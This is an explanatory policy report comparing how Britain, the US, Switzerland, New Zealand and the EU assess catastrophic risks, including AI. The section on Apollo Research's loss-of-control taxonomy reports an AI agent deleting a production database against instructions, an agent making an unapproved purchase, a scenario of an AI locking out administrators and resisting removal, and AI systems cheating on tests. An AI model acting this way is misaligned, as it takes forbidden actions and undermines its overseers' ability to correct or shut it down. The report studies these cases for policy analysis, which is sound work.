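By mid-2026 officials had widened pandemic planning to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread, according to the Cabinet Office. They had also used the PEGASUS exercise to inform a new pandemic strategy, which runs to 2030, and had tried out independent panels to scrutinise preparations for the largest emergencies. The government published the strategy in March 2026, after promising it for autumn 2025. It had also promised written expectations for lead departments by the end of 2025 but was still working on them in March 2026, and the existing guidance on the lead department's role dated from 2004.

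The UK Government's pandemic entry now covers an unknown pathogen. A separate entry covers outbreaks of emerging diseases such as Ebola, with the same likelihood score and an impact score one step lower. The broader pandemic entry closes the gap that COVID-19 exposed, but it shows only that officials expect a wider range of diseases. The promised report on PEGASUS should be better evidence of whether they could handle a pandemic.

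### How space weather got its score

Space weather is a disturbance near the Earth, mainly from the Sun. It usually causes little more than polar lights, according to *Severe space weather*, an earlier register entry by the Cabinet Office. Larger eruptions disturb the Earth's magnetic field and can send unexpected currents through long power lines. Charged particles from the Sun can damage electronics, and solar flares can interrupt radio. The largest storm on record, the Carrington event of September 1859, reportedly gave telegraph operators electric shocks and started small fires.

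The National Audit Office's *The UK’s resilience to severe space weather* (2026), a study by the independent spending watchdog, dates the entry to 2011. The Covid-19 Inquiry lists editions of the public register for 2010 and 2012 but none for 2011, so that date may refer to the classified assessment, which officials then revised every year. The case for listing the storm is that modern society depends on technology. A repeat of the 1859 storm could disrupt air travel for weeks, interrupt satellite navigation and cut power in some areas. The power cuts could last up to a day if protective systems trip, or months if transformers fail. In 2022 the Met Office, the national weather service, estimated the cost to the UK at about £9 billion, though this figure is uncertain.

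The Met Office assesses the risk of severe space weather for the government. Its scenario is one to two weeks of extreme solar activity, including at least one event about as large as the one in 1859. In 2025 the government put the likelihood at 5–25% over five years, and the 2026 register rates the impact as "significant".

The historical count alone would not support that score, because one such storm in about 167 years implies a chance of roughly 3% over five years, just below the official band. A single event is also weak evidence of a rate. By standard statistical methods, that count is compatible with any five-year chance from under 0.1% to about 15%, a range that overlaps four of the register's five likelihood bands.

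Assessors had other evidence, however. In March 1989 a smaller storm cut off power to six million people in Canada for nine hours. In July 2012 a storm comparable to the Carrington event missed the Earth. An independent committee, the Space Environment Impacts Expert Group, reviews the science for the government. *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (Hapgood, Horne, Angling and colleagues, 2026) describes the conditions that threaten each kind of system, a reasonable worst case for each, and the quality of the knowledge behind it. The latest edition adds better modelling of how currents from a storm would affect the British electricity grid.

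Specialists can therefore estimate the effects of a storm larger than any that has hit modern equipment, because they can measure smaller storms and model the equipment. Early results from a reassessment of the electricity system suggest that the direct danger to some parts of it is lower than engineers had thought, while its exposure to failures in telecoms and data services is growing. But nobody knows how much damage charged particles would do to modern microchips, and the economic estimates assume a complete loss of satellite navigation, although in a real storm the signal would come and go.

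### What officials built after the listing

The clearest result is the Met Office's Space Weather Operations Centre, which opened in 2014 and is one of a few in the world that operate around the clock. Its budget was £6.7 million in 2025–26 and will average £11.2 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. Forecasters abroad draw on its expertise. The UK has also committed about £300 million to Vigil, a European satellite due for launch in 2031 that should improve forecasts of when a solar eruption will reach Earth.

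The centre can estimate 18 to 96 hours ahead when a large solar eruption will reach Earth, but it can judge the eruption's strength reliably only about half an hour before it arrives. Solar flares arrive without warning. The UK has no space weather satellites and depends mostly on American ones, several of which are past their design life.

The National Audit Office found that preparations to use the forecasts are much weaker. The government published a strategy in 2021 with 12 commitments, but it set no target for how resilient the country should be and provided no extra money. Officials stopped formally tracking the commitments in August 2023. The energy department, which coordinated the work until 2025, assigned the equivalent of half a full-time employee to it. The cross-government steering group is supposed to meet every quarter, but auditors saw no evidence of a meeting between December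 2024 and November 2025.

In 2023 the energy department asked for summaries of response plans for 14 sectors and received six. Only the aviation summary included specific planning for space weather. Separate inquiries showed that the electricity industry also had specific plans. An exercise in July 2024 revealed that nobody had arranged to notify Local Resilience Forums of a severe storm. That December, officials put a planned series of larger simulations on hold because departments had made too little progress on their plans. They have also not decided what they would want the public to do.

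A geomagnetic storm in May 2024, the largest since 2003, gave forecasters and the electricity industry some practice, and the government judged that the arrangements had worked well. The storm did little damage, so it did not show how departments would cope with widespread failures.

### Why the results differ

A respected forecasting service followed the register's entry on space weather, while the plan that followed its entry on influenza failed against a coronavirus. The difference is partly due to the hazards themselves. Solar storms vary in size and timing, but they damage equipment in a few known ways, so one very large storm is a reasonable guide to others. Pathogens vary in how they spread and whom they kill, so a plan that suits influenza may not suit another disease. Nobody can prevent a solar storm, so it makes sense to accept the event and plan to limit the damage, but the Inquiry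 criticised this approach to a pandemic.

Existing institutions also mattered. The Met Office already issued forecasts and warnings day and night, so it could add space weather to work it knew how to do. No comparable institution existed for mass testing and tracing, and planners who believed that nobody could contain a pandemic had little reason to create one. Parts of space weather planning have had the same problem. Since August 2023 officials have looked for a policy team to take responsibility for damage to microchips, and by March 2026 none had agreed.

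The comparison may also make space weather planning look better than it is, because only the pandemic preparations have been tested by a disaster. Before 2020 many people considered the UK well prepared for a pandemic. The auditors found that officials planning for space weather rely on one main scenario, have weak plans for several sectors and have not acted on all the lessons of their exercises. The Inquiry made very similar criticisms of pandemic planning. A storm on the scale of the one in 1859 could expose failures as serious in their own way as those of 2020.

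### Whether a listing leads to preparation

Neither case can show what the entries caused, because nobody can observe what Britain would have done without them. The Met Office opened its space weather centre three years after space weather entered the assessment, but scientific and commercial interest might have led it to do so anyway. In 2003, eight years before the government listed the risk, National Grid had already begun to require that new transformers resist currents from solar storms.

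The best evidence that listing a risk has an effect comes from government spending. Listing does not automatically bring the lead department any funds. But in the 2025 Spending Review the Cabinet Office asked departments, for the first time, which of their bids would make the country more resilient to risks in the national assessment, and used the answers to advise the Treasury. Space weather was a large part of the case for five spending packages, and all five received funding. The listing was only one influence, since most of these projects already existed and several also served other purposes.

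The Inquiry concluded that deaths and economic damage from the pandemic might both have been lower if the UK had been better prepared, according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. That conclusion is about preparation, not about whether the register had an entry for pandemics. Without the influenza scenario, officials might have had no pandemic plan, or they might have kept a more open mind about the next disease.

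The same register entry on space weather applied to all the exposed sectors, which allows a partial comparison between them. Electricity and aviation developed specific procedures, but most of the others did not. Electricity companies knew how storms could damage their equipment, had regulation that encouraged investment, and could act on a warning, for example by shutting down a transformer at risk. Departments without plans told officials that they had competing priorities, too few resources or no means of working with the companies concerned. Some could not turn the science into practical assumptions for their sector, even though the risk had been on the register for more than ten years.

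## The United States law on global catastrophic risk

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress required the Department of Homeland Security to assess events that could set back civilisation across the world or end the human species. British ministers, by contrast, choose which risks to assess and how much of the result to publish. The first US assessment, published in 2024, includes a chapter on AI but describes the likelihood of an AI catastrophe only as "deeply uncertain".

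### What Congress required

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022. Congress passed it that December as part of the annual defence authorisation act, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), describes global catastrophes as unlikely but calls for the government to prepare better for them. It gives the abuse of AI as one example of an emerging risk.

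The enacted law does not name AI. Its definitions in the U.S. Code give six examples of threats: nuclear war, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, asteroids or comets that strike the Earth, abrupt and serious climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. AI fits the last example, whose wording covers both a terrorist's misuse of a model and an accidental loss of control. The Act defines a *global catastrophic risk* as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back civilisation on a global scale, and an *existential risk* as the potential for human extinction.

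The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinate the assessment. They must involve senior officials from across the government, including the Treasury, the Defense Department, the space agency NASA and the president's national security adviser. The secretary had to send the first report to four congressional committees by 23 December 2023 and must send another every ten years. Among other things, each report must include:

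- expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences
- similar estimates for the most worrying individual threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible"
- a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and why
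- an explanation of what limits the assessment, and how research, money or legal powers could help

The feasibility condition applies only to the estimates for individual threats, not to the estimate of the total. The 30-year period is much longer than the two or five years in the British method, so a rare event is more likely to occur within it. A hazard with a 1% chance over five years has a chance of nearly 6% over thirty, if the rate stays constant.

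The Act also requires the secretary to add an annex to each of the operational plans that align federal agencies' work in an emergency. Each annex must contain a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, whatever its cause. The U.S. Code requires planners to assume that several levels of critical infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces cannot help much. They must also describe how the government would alert the public during periods of elevated threat, and how it would encourage people to prepare without relying on government relief.

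This resembles the British practice of planning for consequences that many risks share. A city without electricity needs food and water whether a solar storm or an AI system has disabled the grid. The American assumptions are unusually harsh, though, because they include the loss of most outside help.

The law's weak point is that Congress set no deadline for the annex. FEMA must lead an exercise within a year of the annex, and the secretary must report to Congress on the exercise within a year after that. If officials never write the annex, neither the exercise nor the report falls due.

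The Senate committee had approved a stronger bill that would have required the president to set up an interagency committee within 90 days and to report on whether the government's plans for continuing to operate were adequate for each catastrophe. It would also have required an unclassified version of the assessment and a public version of the strategy. The enacted text includes none of these requirements and gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the work.

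### RAND's assessment of six hazards

The department gave the work to a research centre that RAND, a policy research organisation, runs for it. The resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews unclassified research on each hazard. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, dates its publication to around the end of October 2024, some ten months after the deadline for the report to Congress. A notice in the assessment says that its results do not necessarily reflect the department's official opinion or policy. The British register, by contrast, is the government's own judgement.

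Willis and colleagues used the six examples in the law as the scope of their study. For emerging technologies, they chose AI and synthetic biology, and they covered synthetic biology under pandemics. AI has a chapter because of how they read the law, and later authors could choose a different technology.

They considered four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in society, and the loss of human capabilities such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. They argued that counting deaths alone was not enough, because an event that killed relatively few people could still bring government and society to a halt. Their lowest band for deaths is "millions or fewer" and their highest is "billions or more". This scale separates the very large disasters that the top British band groups together.

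The table condenses their findings.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Most serious consequences | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | once in about 10 million years | global devastation, possible extinction | geological record, observations of asteroids and comets |
| Supervolcano | once in about 15,000 years | damage to the environment and ecosystems | clear that such eruptions happen, limited on timing and global effects |
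| Nuclear war | estimates from negligible to over 80% this century | hundreds of millions killed directly, billions indirectly | good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Climate change | under 1% for warming above 4°C | death, disruption, degraded ecosystems | robust in the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Pandemic | no figure in the summary | mass illness and death, economic disruption | strong for natural pandemics, little for engineered ones |
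| AI | "deeply uncertain" | worsens other catastrophes, destabilises society, could disempower humanity | little data, little rigorous modelling |

Over the 30 years that Congress specified, these rates give a supereruption a chance of about 0.2% and a large asteroid impact a chance of about 0.0003%, making the eruption roughly 670 times as likely. Both would fall in the lowest likelihood band of the British matrix, so a planner using it could not see the difference.

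The assessment's summary gives no probability for all the hazards combined, although Congress had asked for one, and Willis and colleagues did not list that estimate among the tasks they undertook. They concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably increase further over the next decade. They expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay constant or fall and the other risks to grow, but they could not say with any confidence how much the risk from AI would change.

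### Why AI has no number

Geologists can date old craters, and astronomers can track objects that might hit the Earth. An AI catastrophe has no precedent, and its likelihood, unlike the rate of impacts, depends partly on choices that developers and governments have yet to make.

Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not building the assessment around probabilities. The first was the lack of evidence. They considered expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability judgements from specialists, but expected it to work badly for risks that are very new or poorly understood. They would have had little confidence in such figures "derived from any source for the foreseeable future". As the first section mentioned, American security professionals will give a figure for loss of control when surveyed, so the difficulty is how reliable those figures are.

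The second reason was that the six hazards arise in very different ways. Supervolcanoes are natural, nuclear war depends on human decisions, and AI is a new technology that people are developing for its benefits. They argued that a single ranking by probability would hide more information than it revealed.

Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about every hazard: how it might unfold, what harm it could do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. Setting out the steps from cause to harm lets an assessor see which steps are poorly understood and where someone could intervene. Planners can then test their preparations against that account. The axes of Willis and colleagues' chart are the quality of the evidence and the geographic extent of the consequences. The chart has separate entries for AI's effects on existing risks and for "unaligned artificial general intelligence",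 meaning a highly capable AI system whose aims conflict with human ones.

The summary gives a range of estimates for nuclear war but none for AI. Both risks depend on human decisions, so that dependence cannot fully explain the missing estimate. The difference is that researchers understand the direct effects of nuclear weapons well, so a planner can work out what a given attack would do even without knowing how likely it is. For AI, there is little evidence about either the effects or the likelihood.

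Officials have to compare hazards to divide a budget between them, and because the assessment gives no number for AI, they may rely on an estimate that nobody has stated or examined. Some readers may also assume that a risk without a number is small. Willis and colleagues warn against a similar mistake when they explain that low confidence in an outcome is not the same as low probability. They could have given the range of published estimates for AI in the summary, as they did for nuclear war. The range is too wide to help rank hazards, but it would show how much specialists disagree.

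Willis and colleagues also avoided deciding how much weight to give to extinction. Some philosophers hold that even a tiny chance of it should dominate policy, because so many future lives are at stake. Critics reply that this neglects people harmed today by climate change or biased AI systems. Willis and colleagues looked for measures that both sides could support, such as improving communities' ability to cope with both today's disasters and worse ones later.

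The assessment is least convincing on how to respond to an AI emergency. For prevention, Willis and colleagues list options such as building safe systems, pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions and being able to roll back a system. For response and recovery, they mark AI "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. Yet they found that AI could worsen nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They list ways to respond to all three, and stockpiled food and medicine would be just as useful if AI had contributed to the disaster.

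More generally, they recommend funding research to reduce uncertainty and writing plans once adequate evidence supports an assessment. Research on AI would then come well before a plan for it. They also want planners to adapt to uncertainties that research cannot resolve, which leaves some room to act sooner.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) puts more emphasis on acting early, since waiting for definitive evidence may be dangerous. It uses a formula familiar in American national security: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. AI could raise all three factors by making attackers more capable, adding complexity to opaque systems and leaving less time to respond. If it doubled each factor, the risk would be eight times as large. An assessor can calculate that increase without knowing the original risk, but still has to judge how much each factor has changed.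 The formula suits loss of control less well because, as the Federation notes, weak oversight of a powerful AI system is a vulnerability that could turn the system itself into a threat.

### A monetary threshold for loss of control

A government can decide how bad an event must be to count as a national emergency before anyone estimates its likelihood. American officials did this in 2011 in the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the homeland security department led with the intelligence agencies and others. They wanted to identify the incidents that most threatened the country's security at home, and they set thresholds for a "national-level event". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, report two of the economic thresholds:

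- more than $100 million in direct losses from an earthquake, flood, hurricane, wildfire or cyber attack on physical infrastructure
- $1 billion or more in losses from a cyber attack on data

Stix and colleagues needed a threshold because definitions of loss of control vary widely. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that could include a system that cheats on a test. The International AI Safety Report, by a large group of experts, covers only cases with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues worry that if officials apply the term to minor malfunctions, they will seem to be raising false alarms, and others will dismiss the whole subject as speculation.

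They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate an economic cost. For half of these they used existing estimates for the same or a very similar event, and for the other half they made their own rough calculations. They then set the lower limit of loss of control at the $1 billion threshold, adjusted for inflation to about $1.4 billion.

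Events below that limit are *deviation*, which causes some harm or inconvenience but which people can contain fairly easily. In one real example, a coding system deleted a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, bought something without asking.

*Bounded loss of control* begins at the limit. It causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can eventually stop it. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, which severely slows hospitals and ports. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery takes a long time. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict.

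The scenarios do little to determine where the threshold falls. Their estimated costs range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so even the lowest is more than twenty times the threshold. A threshold of $5 billion or $20 billion would have sorted all 12 in the same way. The summary of Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) accordingly describes the taxonomy as approximate.

The choice of threshold matters more in practice. Suppose an AI system outside human control shut down part of the power grid and caused $500 million in direct losses. A cyber attack that did the same would count as a national-level event, because the threshold for attacks on physical infrastructure is $100 million. Under Apollo's measure, the AI incident would be only a deviation, because Stix and colleagues used the higher threshold that officials had set for attacks on data.

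Cost is also a crude measure of control. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate to measure both severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). Their chart therefore cannot distinguish a brief, expensive failure from a cheaper one that nobody can stop. The agents that breached hundreds of American and Australian systems in 2026, however hard they were to stop, would fall under deviation unless the losses reached $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues do accept that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

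They also did not estimate how likely any of the scenarios is, but a threshold would help someone who wanted to try. The question "How likely is an AI catastrophe?" is too vague for specialists to answer consistently. They could answer more usefully if asked how likely it is that an AI system outside human control will cause at least $1.4 billion in damage within five years, and others could later check the result. That sum is roughly a billion pounds, near the line between the third and fourth British impact bands, so an incident could meet Apollo's test and still be well short of "catastrophic" on the British scale.

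### The order for a National Risk Register

President Trump's executive order of March 2025 on state and local preparedness gave officials 240 days, until mid-November 2025, to develop a new National Risk Register that would identify and quantify natural and malicious risks to national infrastructure. The figures were meant to inform federal budgets and investment by states and companies. Willis and colleagues had avoided this kind of quantification when assessing risks to civilisation as a whole.

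An AI-assisted attack on the power grid would fit the order's terms. Loss of control fits them less easily, because an AI agent that causes damage without a hostile person behind it is neither a natural hazard nor clearly a malicious one. The order is an instruction, so it is not evidence that officials finished the register or included AI in it. The register is also less secure than it would be under an Act of Congress, because a later president can revoke the order without Congress.

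### What a legal duty adds

The Act's clearest benefit is that officials cannot omit a threat merely because it is very unlikely. They must also explain whatever prevents them from assessing a threat properly. As a result, readers of RAND's assessment can see that it gives no numerical estimate for AI and can examine the reasons. Britain's loss-of-control scenarios, by contrast, remain unpublished.

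But the duty leaves officials wide discretion. They decide whether AI is one of the emerging technologies worth a chapter, and the enacted text does not require them to publish the result. The Department of Homeland Security published its first assessment long after the report was due, and the Act contains no penalty for lateness.

The ten-year interval between reports is a more serious problem for AI than for asteroids, because the rate of asteroid impacts will hardly change in that time. The 2024 assessment could remain the latest one under the Act until the end of 2033, when the next report is due. The British government, which has no comparable duty to assess global catastrophes, published editions of its register in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

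The British system is also better connected to planning, because each entry has a lead department. The American law makes the secretary responsible for the assessment and the annexes, but it assigns no department to prepare specifically for an AI catastrophe.

Whether the Act improves preparation depends mainly on the annexes and the exercise. In 2024 Willis and colleagues described their analysis as the foundation for those later steps, so their report cannot show whether officials completed them. Congress could strengthen the duty by setting a date for the annexes and requiring more frequent assessments of risks that change quickly. It could make both changes before anyone settles the probability of an AI catastrophe.

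## Swiss, New Zealand, European Union and Chinese assessments

Switzerland calculates expected losses, which the British matrix leaves out. Its civil protection office estimates how often a disaster will happen, converts the damage into money and publishes the average loss per year. Its latest analysis covers 44 hazards, none of which is an AI catastrophe. Two New Zealand researchers argue that national assessments generally omit the largest risks. The European Union has promised an assessment for all its members. China's 2025 national emergency plan covers how officials respond to emergencies but does not score their likelihood, so it has no figures to compare with Switzerland's.

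### Counting in years and francs

Swiss officials update their national risk analysis every five years, most recently in February 2026. According to the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026), they first outline significant, major and extreme versions of each hazard. For an earthquake, these have magnitudes of about 5.5, 6.5 and 7.0. Experts then score only the major version, which is serious enough to concern the whole country but still plausible.

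Six to 25 experts attend each workshop. They use the Delphi method, in which people first write down their estimates alone to limit others' influence. The group then looks at the spread of estimates, those with the lowest and highest explain their reasoning, and anyone may revise their own. If the group can't agree, officials take an average. Of the 265 experts who contributed to this edition, 180 worked in the public sector and 17 in academia.

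For accidents and natural disasters, experts state the likelihood as a *return period*, the average number of years between events. A return period of 50 years means a 2% chance in any one year. Two "50-year" floods could still come in successive years.

The Swiss office sorts return periods into eight classes. The most frequent class covers events expected once in 30 years or more often, and the rarest covers those expected less than once in 30,000 years. The lowest British band, a chance below 0.2% over five years, covers all events rarer than about once in 2,500 years. The Swiss scale divides that range into three whole classes and part of a fourth. The supervolcanic eruption and the large asteroid impact that RAND (2024) assessed for the US government both fall in the lowest British band but in different Swiss classes.

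Experts estimate the damage with 12 indicators, which cover people, the environment, the economy and society. The office puts a price on each unit of harm, roughly what society would pay to avoid it:

- a death: 7.4 million Swiss francs (CHF)
- a life-threatening injury: CHF 500,000
- a day without an essential good or service, such as drinking water or electricity: CHF 500 per person
- a square kilometre of damaged ecosystem: CHF 330,000 per year

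Adding these up gives a total for each scenario, and dividing that total by the return period gives the average loss per year. The table shows three results from the main report of the Office fédéral de la protection de la population, *Rapport sur l'analyse nationale des risques* (2026), with each return period converted into the five-year chance that British assessors use.

| Scenario | Return period | Total damage | Average loss per year | Chance over five years |
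|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | about 30 years | CHF 100–300 billion | CHF 8.8 billion | about 15% |
| Power cut in several cantons | about 30 years | CHF 3–10 billion | CHF 260 million | about 15% |
| Magnitude 6.5 earthquake | about 1,200 years | CHF 100–300 billion | CHF 130 million | about 0.4% |

The pandemic's yearly loss is about 34 times that of the power cut, which is equally likely, and about 68 times that of the earthquake, which does similar damage but happens much less often. A matrix with five bands shows the direction of these differences but not their size.

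The same calculation works for much rarer events. A disaster that cost CHF 1 trillion and happened once in 10,000 years would have an average loss of CHF 100 million per year, not far below the earthquake's. If it happened once in a million years, the average loss would be CHF 1 million per year, a difference the British matrix would not show.

### What the Swiss totals leave out

The Swiss scales also have ceilings. The top class for deaths is "over 10,000", and if experts choose that class instead of giving a number, the office counts 17,000 deaths. It would then count less than 2% of the deaths in a disaster that killed a million people.

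They have no such option for four kinds of harm that they assess in words: violations of Swiss territory, damage to cultural heritage, damage to the country's reputation and loss of public confidence in government. The worst class of each counts as CHF 87 billion. A lasting foreign occupation of a significant part of Switzerland therefore adds about as much to the total as 12,000 deaths. No indicator measures people's control over their own institutions, which a permanent loss of control to AI would threaten. The closest indicator, loss of public confidence in government, is also capped at CHF 87 billion.

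The choice of scenario can matter even more. In the Swiss pandemic scenario, a new influenza virus infects a quarter of the population and kills 0.2% of those infected, or one resident in 2,000. The British influenza scenario of 2019 was 25 times as deadly, killing one resident in 80, although each government chose its version as a sensible basis for planning. The Swiss scenario is also still an influenza pandemic, and assuming influenza misled British planners before COVID-19.

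Swiss officials deliberately exclude the extreme versions because, they argue, the very high damage from rare extremes could strongly affect priorities "without offering any concrete benefits for contingency planning". British officials leave out extremes for much the same reason. As a result, the Swiss assessment includes few very rare catastrophes, although its scale is fine enough to distinguish between them.

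The Federal Office for Civil Protection also keeps the experts' individual estimates private, so readers can't see how far they disagreed. This matters little for floods but a great deal for AI. If one expert expects a disaster once in 50 years and another once in 50,000, the average of the two periods is about 25,000 years, but the average of the two annual chances is about 1%, or once in 100 years. Either result alone would badly mislead readers about what the experts thought.

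### Attacks without a frequency

Swiss experts rate the *plausibility* of each deliberate attack from 1 to 5 instead of estimating how often it will occur. The office considers frequency estimates too unreliable for attacks because attackers change their plans and there are few cases to count. The rating is the average of two judgements, one of the attackers' intent and ability and one of the attack's feasibility. For most attacks, the intelligence service judges whether anyone is trying to carry them out, and experts consider similar attacks anywhere in the world.

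As a result, Swiss officials calculate no average yearly loss for an attack and plot attacks on a separate chart. They warn against comparing a plausibility score with a frequency. British assessors convert their judgements about attackers into a percentage, which lets them compare a terrorist attack with a flood but may give a false impression of precision. The Swiss method is more cautious, but a finance minister can't use it to decide whether to spend the next million francs on cyber defence or flood barriers.

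The plausibility rating for the Swiss cyberattack scenario depends on judgements that AI could change. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's public brochure *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026) describes individual cyberattacks as "highly plausible" and already a regular occurrence. The scored scenario, a campaign against several sectors over many months, is only "somewhat plausible". Experts thought such a campaign would be very complex to carry out and saw no concrete sign of a likely perpetrator. If AI agents did most of the work, the complexity would be a much smaller obstacle.

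### AI as a trend in Switzerland

AI appears in the main Swiss report in a passage on long-term trends. The Office fédéral de la protection de la population groups it with robotics and biotechnology as "converging" technologies that offer opportunities but carry considerable risks. Automation can make critical infrastructure easier to monitor and manage, but it raises the risk of system failures and targeted cyberattacks. The office gives the example of a coordinated attack on electricity distributors, whose networks are increasingly interconnected. A chart of how trends affect particular hazards has one category for digitalisation and another for unmanned systems and autonomous robots, but no separate category for AI.

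This resembles Britain's treatment of AI as a chronic risk, though Britain gives AI a chapter and requires the owners of acute risks to report on it. Neither country publishes a scenario in which AI itself causes a national emergency.

The Swiss rules would allow an AI catastrophe scenario. Officials can select a hazard that has already caused a disaster in Switzerland, has done great damage abroad, or merely has the potential to cause a disaster. The current list includes the release of smallpox at a trade fair, the explosion of a 20-metre meteoroid over a populated area, and an armed conflict in which a hostile state occupies a border region. The office wrote the conflict scenario to prepare people for the stages of an escalation and does not claim to predict one.

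Data centre failure is a related risk, since AI systems run in data centres. Swiss officials removed a scenario in which a data centre failed completely and lost all its data, because they judged that cloud services had made it out of date. A few months later, the British government added two entries on data infrastructure. The scenarios differ, since the Swiss one concerned a single centre, but the two governments reached opposite conclusions about whether such failures deserve an entry.

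The likelihood of an AI scenario would be awkward to express as a return period. A 100-year flood happens about ten times in a thousand years, a measure that makes sense because rivers change fairly slowly, but nobody expects AI to pose the same danger for that long. An annual probability for the next few years would avoid the problem, and the office already treats the two measures as equivalent. The next full edition is due in 2030, but officials consider possible new hazards continuously and can add them to the matrices after studying them.

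### Boyd and Wilson's criticism

In 2023 two New Zealand researchers, Boyd and Wilson, argued in *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk* that governments do not explain or justify the basic assumptions of their national risk assessments, and that they omit almost all the largest risks. They invented six risks with different probabilities and consequences, and found that the order of the risks changed when they varied four assumptions: the period covered, the discount rate (how much less a future harm counts than a present one), the choice of scenario, and the rule for ranking the results.

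The top risk in the Swiss results depends on the ranking rule. The pandemic ranks first by average yearly loss, armed conflict by total damage, and an oil shortage by frequency, though the shortage does limited harm because Switzerland holds compulsory stocks. All three rankings are correct, and a government that published only one would have made a policy choice for its readers.

Discounting matters most when risks peak at different times. At 3% per year, a CHF 100 billion loss in five years is worth about CHF 86 billion today, and a CHF 200 billion loss in 50 years is worth about CHF 46 billion, so the smaller loss ranks higher. A high discount rate or a short assessment period will make the danger from AI look smaller if that danger is growing, but will make little difference if the main danger comes in the next few years.

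Even after discounting future harm substantially and counting only people alive at the time, Boyd and Wilson found that global catastrophic and existential risks were probably far more important than their absence from national registers suggests. Their finding did not rely on the idea that trillions of future lives outweigh everything else.

Switzerland has about nine million residents. At the Swiss figure of CHF 7.4 million per death, an event that killed all of them would cost about CHF 67 trillion. If such an event happened once in 100,000 years, the average loss would be about CHF 670 million per year. That is more than twice the average annual loss from the power cut, which ranks fourth among the hazards with a return period.

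That result depends almost entirely on the assumed frequency of once in 100,000 years. If the frequency is once in 10 million years, the loss falls to about CHF 7 million and the event drops far down the list. The price is also doubtful at this scale, because economists derived it from what people would pay to reduce ordinary accident and health risks, whereas this event would leave nobody alive to pay. The calculation is a good reason to examine such risks, as Boyd and Wilson want, but it isn't enough to rank them.

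A commentary from New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC) proposes nuclear war as a representative catastrophe for the country to analyse, and argues that an event with a 1% chance per year would be "almost inevitable" this century. That is an overstatement, since a constant 1% chance per year gives about 63% over a full hundred years, but a risk that high is still far too high to leave out of a national assessment.

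### Their remedies

Boyd and Wilson recommend that governments consult experts and an informed public much more widely. In a summary, they note that users of national risk assessments often can't see the basis for the assumptions, that the public may never have debated and approved them, and that future generations also have a stake. Wider consultation would make the assumptions more legitimate and expose weak evidence to criticism.

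This remedy suits assumptions that depend on values, such as how much to discount a death in 2060 or how much extra weight to give to an event that ends a society, because citizens have as good a claim to set them as officials do. But a public meeting won't settle a factual question such as the probability that an AI system escapes human control.

The other remedy is a new institution. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Policy Quarterly*, found that New Zealand's efforts to reduce risk did not deal adequately with global catastrophic and existential threats. They wanted a central body that would look ahead, bring risks together and coordinate the response. They said it should be apolitical, transparent, adaptable and accountable, and set out several ways to organise it. Such a body could keep working on a danger that no department owns, which was the problem Britain had with space weather and microchips.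 It would be difficult to make the body both apolitical and accountable, because decisions about how much to spend on unlikely disasters are political.

The Swiss office cites Boyd and Wilson's 2023 paper among works that critically examine national risk analyses. The office addresses part of their criticism by publishing its prices, classes and rules for choosing hazards. It explains risk aversion, the tendency to give one huge disaster more weight than its average loss would justify, and tells readers to allow for it. But it does not score extreme scenarios, and the public receives the results in a brochure and a leaflet after the experts have finished.

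### The European Union's promised assessment

In March 2025 the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief launched the Preparedness Union Strategy, an action plan for all kinds of emergencies. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to JOIN(2025)130* (2025), EU crisis management is mostly reactive, and the Union lacks an integrated assessment of risks, threats and their cascading effects, including those that begin outside its borders. The strategy's key actions include a comprehensive assessment, planned for 2026.

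Researchers have already produced a report to support the strategy, *Analysis of risks Europe is facing*. It reviews scientific publications and EU institutions' reports, examines 47 risks, and discusses cross-border risks and high-impact, low-probability events. In July 2026 the member states' ambassadors also sent ministers the Council of the European Union's *Common Understanding* (2026), which assesses threats in the EU's "strategic environment". Its scope is narrower than that of the strategy's comprehensive assessment, which should also cover natural disasters and accidents.

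A joint EU assessment could capture the total harm from an AI failure that affects many countries, which national assessments can miss. If a failure cost each of the 27 member states €1 billion, a national assessor who counted only domestic harm would record a moderately expensive incident, while an EU assessor would record a loss of €27 billion. The EU assessor would still need a separate estimate of how likely the failure is.

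The table sets these documents beside the British and American ones.

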